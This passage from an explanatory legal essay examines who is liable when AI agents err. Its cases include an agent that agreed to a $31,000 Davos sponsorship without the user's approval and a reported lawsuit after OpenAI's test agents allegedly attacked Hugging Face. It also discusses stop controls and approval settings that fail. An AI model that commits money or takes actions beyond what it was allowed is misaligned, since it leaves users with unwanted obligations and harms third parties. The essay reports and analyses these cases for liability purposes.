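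A provider that runs its own agent can't blame a careless user. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI after 700 of its agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI built the agents and was testing them itself. Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that the law had no clear answer for such break-ins. The law is much clearer about a promise in an email, because contract law has dealt with messages sent on somebody's behalf for centuries.

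The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract.

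The directive will matter for very few messages, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy by itself, so a wrong refund or a leaked address falls outside it. But the customer whose kettle gave her an electric shock might have a claim against the tool's maker if the tool told her the kettle was safe and she was then badly hurt.

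The customer would still face a dispute over what counts as a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The maker could argue that a wrong email is only information, and the customer could answer that the software that wrote it was defective. Her argument seems the better one, since the maker sold a system for producing answers, not a text, but no court has ruled on it. An older tool could also come under the new rules if a later update changed it substantially.

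### The agent that agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship

CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means* retells a widely repeated New York Times story about an agent's unauthorised promise. A user asked an agent to help secure a meeting at Davos, the Swiss resort that hosts the World Economic Forum each year. The agent found suitable people, wrote to them, followed up, negotiated, and then agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without asking the user. CommBox sells customer-service software and has an interest in alarming its readers. According to its headline, the agent spent the money, but the article describes only an agreement and doesn't establish whether the user owed or paid anything.

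Whether the user owed the money depends first on whose acceptance it was. Under the American act, or a law based on UNCITRAL's, it would very probably be the user's, since the user set the agent to work, let it write to people, and would have benefited from the meeting. Swiss law might apply instead. Ruggle explains in *When AI Agents Pay* that an AI agent can't hold authority under the Swiss rules on representation, because it isn't a legal person. A court would have to ask when a decision the software made alone counts as the user's.

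Ruggle's example of a clear instruction is to book a suitable hotel in Geneva for no more than 700 francs. The user doesn't know which hotel the agent will choose but has accepted any price up to the limit. According to CommBox, the Davos user had asked for help getting a meeting. That request didn't specify an amount, and it isn't obvious that the user had agreed to pay for a meeting at all.

The user's main problem, however, is that the event's organiser couldn't see the instruction. Section 10 of the American act wouldn't help, because the software made the error. Article 8 of the model law would help only if the organiser knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect the deal. Sponsorships at Davos are expensive, so an offer at the going rate would raise no suspicion. The user's case would be stronger if the emails had come from an "AI assistant", or if the organiser had asked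 for a signed contract and never got one. Either would have given the organiser some reason to check with a person before counting on the money.

Even a binding agreement might cost the user much less than $31,000. Suppose the user cancelled the next morning and the organiser sold the place to another sponsor for $25,000. The organiser's loss would be about $6,000 plus expenses, and courts generally don't compensate a seller for losses it could reasonably have avoided. But a user who noticed the agreement, said nothing and went to the event as a sponsor would probably owe the whole sum. As with a wrong refund, the practical advice is to write to the other side at once.

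The user could then make a claim against the provider. If the product had a setting to ask before spending and the agent ignored it, the user would have a fair claim that the product didn't work as sold, subject to any limit in the terms. If there was no such setting, or the user had left it off, the claim would be weak. CommBox rightly concludes that the agent should never have had the power to commit money. A gateway that held any message containing a sum of money would have stopped the agreement, and the user would have had to answer only one question.

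### Who should bear the loss

A recipient will usually do best to claim against the sender, whose name is on the message. Who should bear the cost in the end depends on who could have prevented the failure. The table gives a reasonable division of that cost for five common failures. No court has adopted it, but it fits the rules above. In the customer-service inbox, the company is both sender and tool operator, while a hospital doctor or a private user is only the sender.

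| Failure | Sender | Tool operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Bears most of the loss if she could have checked the fact, as a lawyer can check a citation | Bears most of it if reviewers had no time or no access to the records | Shares it if it knew the model often invented such facts and hid this |
| Wrong recipient | Bears it if the screen showed her the wrong address and she approved it | Bears it if it let the tool choose addresses freely | Bears it if the software sent the message somewhere other than the address on the screen |
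| Unauthorised promise | Usually has to keep the promise, or pay for reliance on it | Bears most of the loss, because it could have capped the sums the tool may offer | Bears it if the agent broke a limit that the product claimed to enforce |
| Failed stop control | Bears little if she pressed it promptly | Bears it if it never tested the control or left the agent another way to send | Bears most of it if the control didn't do what the provider advertised |
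| Skipped review | Bears it if she had time and chose not to read | Bears most of it if it set an impossible pace or switched review off | Shares it if a misleading label made people think review was on |

When a message sends a customer's data to the wrong person, EU law adds a duty to report the leak. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data must usually tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation may also have to compensate the customer. The provider is liable to the customer too if it broke its own duties under data protection law or went against the organisation's instructions.

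Reviewers rarely have to pay for skipping a review. If an employer set the pace of the work and then took the $40 out of the reviewer's wages, it would be making her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had little control over. In some countries, a company may not have to label an AI-generated message that a person has properly reviewed, but the review doesn't transfer the company's liability to the reviewer.

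### Does sender liability let providers off?

Critics can fairly object that this arrangement lets providers shift risk onto people who know less than they do. The provider chose the model, wrote the permission prompts and set the defaults, and it can see failures across all its clients, while each sender sees only a few.

Suppose a provider's tool drafts 10 million customer replies a day, and a fault puts a wrong $40 refund promise in one of every 10,000. The senders lose $40,000 a day in total, but each loses so little that hardly any would sue. A $200,000 repair would save the senders that much in five days, but it would save the provider nothing unless the fault is losing it clients.

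The argument for holding the sender liable is that it is best placed to check the message. The kettle company has the order record and wrote the 30-day rule, and its reviewer can compare the two for about a dollar. The model's provider could do this only by reading every client's records, which would create a new privacy risk. The company also decides how many drafts one person must review and which messages go out unread, and it keeps the wages it saves. A customer with a $40 complaint also needs one obvious place to take it, without having to find out who built the model.

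The reply is right for errors like the kettle refund, but it is much weaker when nobody outside the provider could have found the fault. A sender can't check a recipient that the screen hides, and she can test a stop control only in the situations she thinks of. She also can't be expected to guess that a setting such as Claude's "Needs approval" doesn't always trigger a request for approval.

The fairest arrangement lets the recipient claim from the sender, then lets the sender recover from the provider for whatever she could not reasonably have checked. Providers' terms undermine the sender's claim by limiting their liability, and a private user can't negotiate those terms. Legislators could make the limits unenforceable where the fault lay in the screen, the permission prompt or the stop control. Providers would pass on some of the cost in higher prices, and small ones might find it hard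 to get insurance. But only providers can fix a misleading prompt, and each fix protects every user.

Under that rule, Robb would still have been liable to Usman for the wasted drive. Whether Robb could have recovered anything from Meta would depend on how clearly the prompt explained "Allow Always" to an ordinary seller.
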